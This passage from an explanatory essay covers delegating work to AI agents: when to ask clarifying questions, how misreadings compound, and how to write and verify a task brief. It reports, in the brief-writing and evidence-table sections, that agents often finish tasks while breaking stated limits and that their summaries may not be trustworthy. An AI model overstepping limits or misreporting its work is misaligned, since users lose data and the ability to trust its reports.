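The rule also favours combining questions. Suppose an agent has three separate doubts, each with a 5% chance of causing a 120-minute loss. Resolving one is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 120 = 4.8 minutes, which doesn't justify a ten-minute interruption. Resolving all three in one message is worth 14.4 minutes, which justifies the interruption if it still takes about ten minutes. Waiting to collect more doubts reduces the benefit, though, because q usually falls as the work proceeds.

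The hardest quantity to estimate is p. Some models report full confidence even when an instruction is incomplete, and nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance of error from a 0.5% one. Testing doesn't help much with error rates this low either. In a note for METR (2026), one of the main time-horizon researchers estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length. The researcher also warns that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, because some need a success rate of at least 98%. When a loss would be severe and permanent, a fixed rule that the agent must confirm before acting is therefore safer than relying on the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty.

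### How small misreadings add up

A long task contains many choices that the request doesn't settle. If an agent makes 20 of them and has an independent 95% chance of interpreting each one correctly, its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To raise that to 90%, it would need to interpret each one correctly about 99.5% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to requirements the user has stated. GPT-4o averaged 85% on 19 requirements, so a reply would meet all of them less than 5% of the time if the failures were independent.

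The choices probably aren't independent, because several often depend on one belief, such as whether the project has finished. Suppose that belief is wrong in 5% of runs and makes all 20 choices wrong, while every choice is right in the other runs. Each choice is then correct in 95% of runs, and so is the whole set. In that case, one question about the project's status could prevent all 20 mistakes.

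Other kinds of dependence make things worse. An early misreading can lead to later ones that the agent would otherwise have avoided, though the agent may notice something odd and go back. Some of the 20 choices won't matter to the user.

Agents generally succeed less often as tasks get longer (*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, 2025). Accumulating errors would produce this pattern, but Kwa and colleagues found that longer tasks also tend to be messier, so the pattern alone doesn't show that small errors are adding up. The 36% chance of getting all 20 choices right is best treated as a warning that high accuracy on each choice doesn't guarantee a good result. A brief can help by settling some choices in advance. If only five were left, the chance of getting them all right would be about 77%.

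### From a vague request to a usable brief

The user who wrote "Clean up the project folder" could begin with the limits, then describe the result, and then say what the agent should work from:

> Don't delete anything. Don't move or rename the raw data. Stay inside the project folder. If the job seems to require breaking one of these limits, stop and ask. The result should be separate subfolders for reports, drafts and exports. Put duplicate exports in a subfolder called "duplicates". If two files have the same name but different contents, keep both. The inputs are everything now in the folder. Put anything older than the last release, on 3 March, in "archive".

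Limits come first because breaking one can do permanent damage and the finished folder may not show that it happened. Writing them first also makes the user think about what she would hate to lose. The brief leaves out formatting details that a model is likely to handle acceptably, but includes the rule about files with the same name, since models are poor at guessing conditional requirements. Where possible, she should also remove the agent's permission to delete files, so that the first limit holds even if the agent misreads it.

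The brief is still ambiguous, because a draft from February could go in "drafts" or "archive". To catch such gaps, the agent should state its plan before it moves anything. The plan should name files and destinations, because "I will organise the folder by type" only repeats the request. If the agent plans to archive 40 old drafts, the user can then object.

She can also have the agent plan the job again from a reworded brief, in a new conversation and on a copy of the folder. If the second plan leaves the old drafts in "drafts", the cause may be an unclear instruction, chance or an error, and any of these is worth checking before the agent acts. Agreement between the plans is weaker evidence, because a model can make the same mistake every time. METR found that a GPT-5 agent failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours.

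After the work, the user should check the result and the limits separately, and not rely on the agent's summary for either. To check the result, she can look for a few files she knows and see whether they are in sensible places. To check the limits, she can use software to compare the folder with a copy made beforehand and confirm that every file still exists with the same contents and that the raw data hasn't moved.

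The evidence for these steps is uneven, and nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

| Step | What researchers have tested | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| State limits, result and inputs | Huang and colleagues found that agents succeeded much less often when any of these was unclear or missing | Putting the limits first |
| Have the agent restate the task | Work cited by Laban and Hayashi found that rewriting instructions to allow for missing details improved replies | That users will spot mistakes in an agent's plan |
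| Run a reworded brief | Rewording changes some answers, and *LHAW* used repeated runs to find tasks whose outcomes varied | That comparing two plans shows which instructions to fix |
| Check result and limits separately | Huang and colleagues found many runs that finished the work but broke a limit | How many violations a user's own checks would catch |

The full procedure is excessive for a folder the user can restore in a minute. The asking rule applies here too, since reading a plan takes her time and is worthwhile only if it prevents a larger expected loss.

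### When the user doesn't know what she wants yet

None of this is enough for an ill-defined task, such as turning the folder into a proper record of the project. The asking rule assumes that a right reading exists and that an answer can supply it. Here the user has not settled on one, so q is close to zero for a question like "What should the record contain?" She can approve the agent's restatement in good faith and still reject the result, because she learns what she wants only by seeing it. The maintainers in METR's 2026 study had a similar difficulty on a smaller scale when they rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted.

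Limits still help, because she may know that the raw data must be kept even if she can't describe the record. Within those limits, small, reversible drafts are more useful than a longer brief. The agent could organise one month of the project in two different ways and ask which she prefers. She can answer that more easily than she can describe the record, and her reasons may reveal requirements she hadn't thought of. A second run is useful here for the opposite reason from before, because its differences from the first give her a choice.

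Revising a task draft by draft spreads the requirements over several turns, which tends to lower a model's performance. After one or two drafts, the user should therefore start again with a single brief that states what she has decided and what she disliked.
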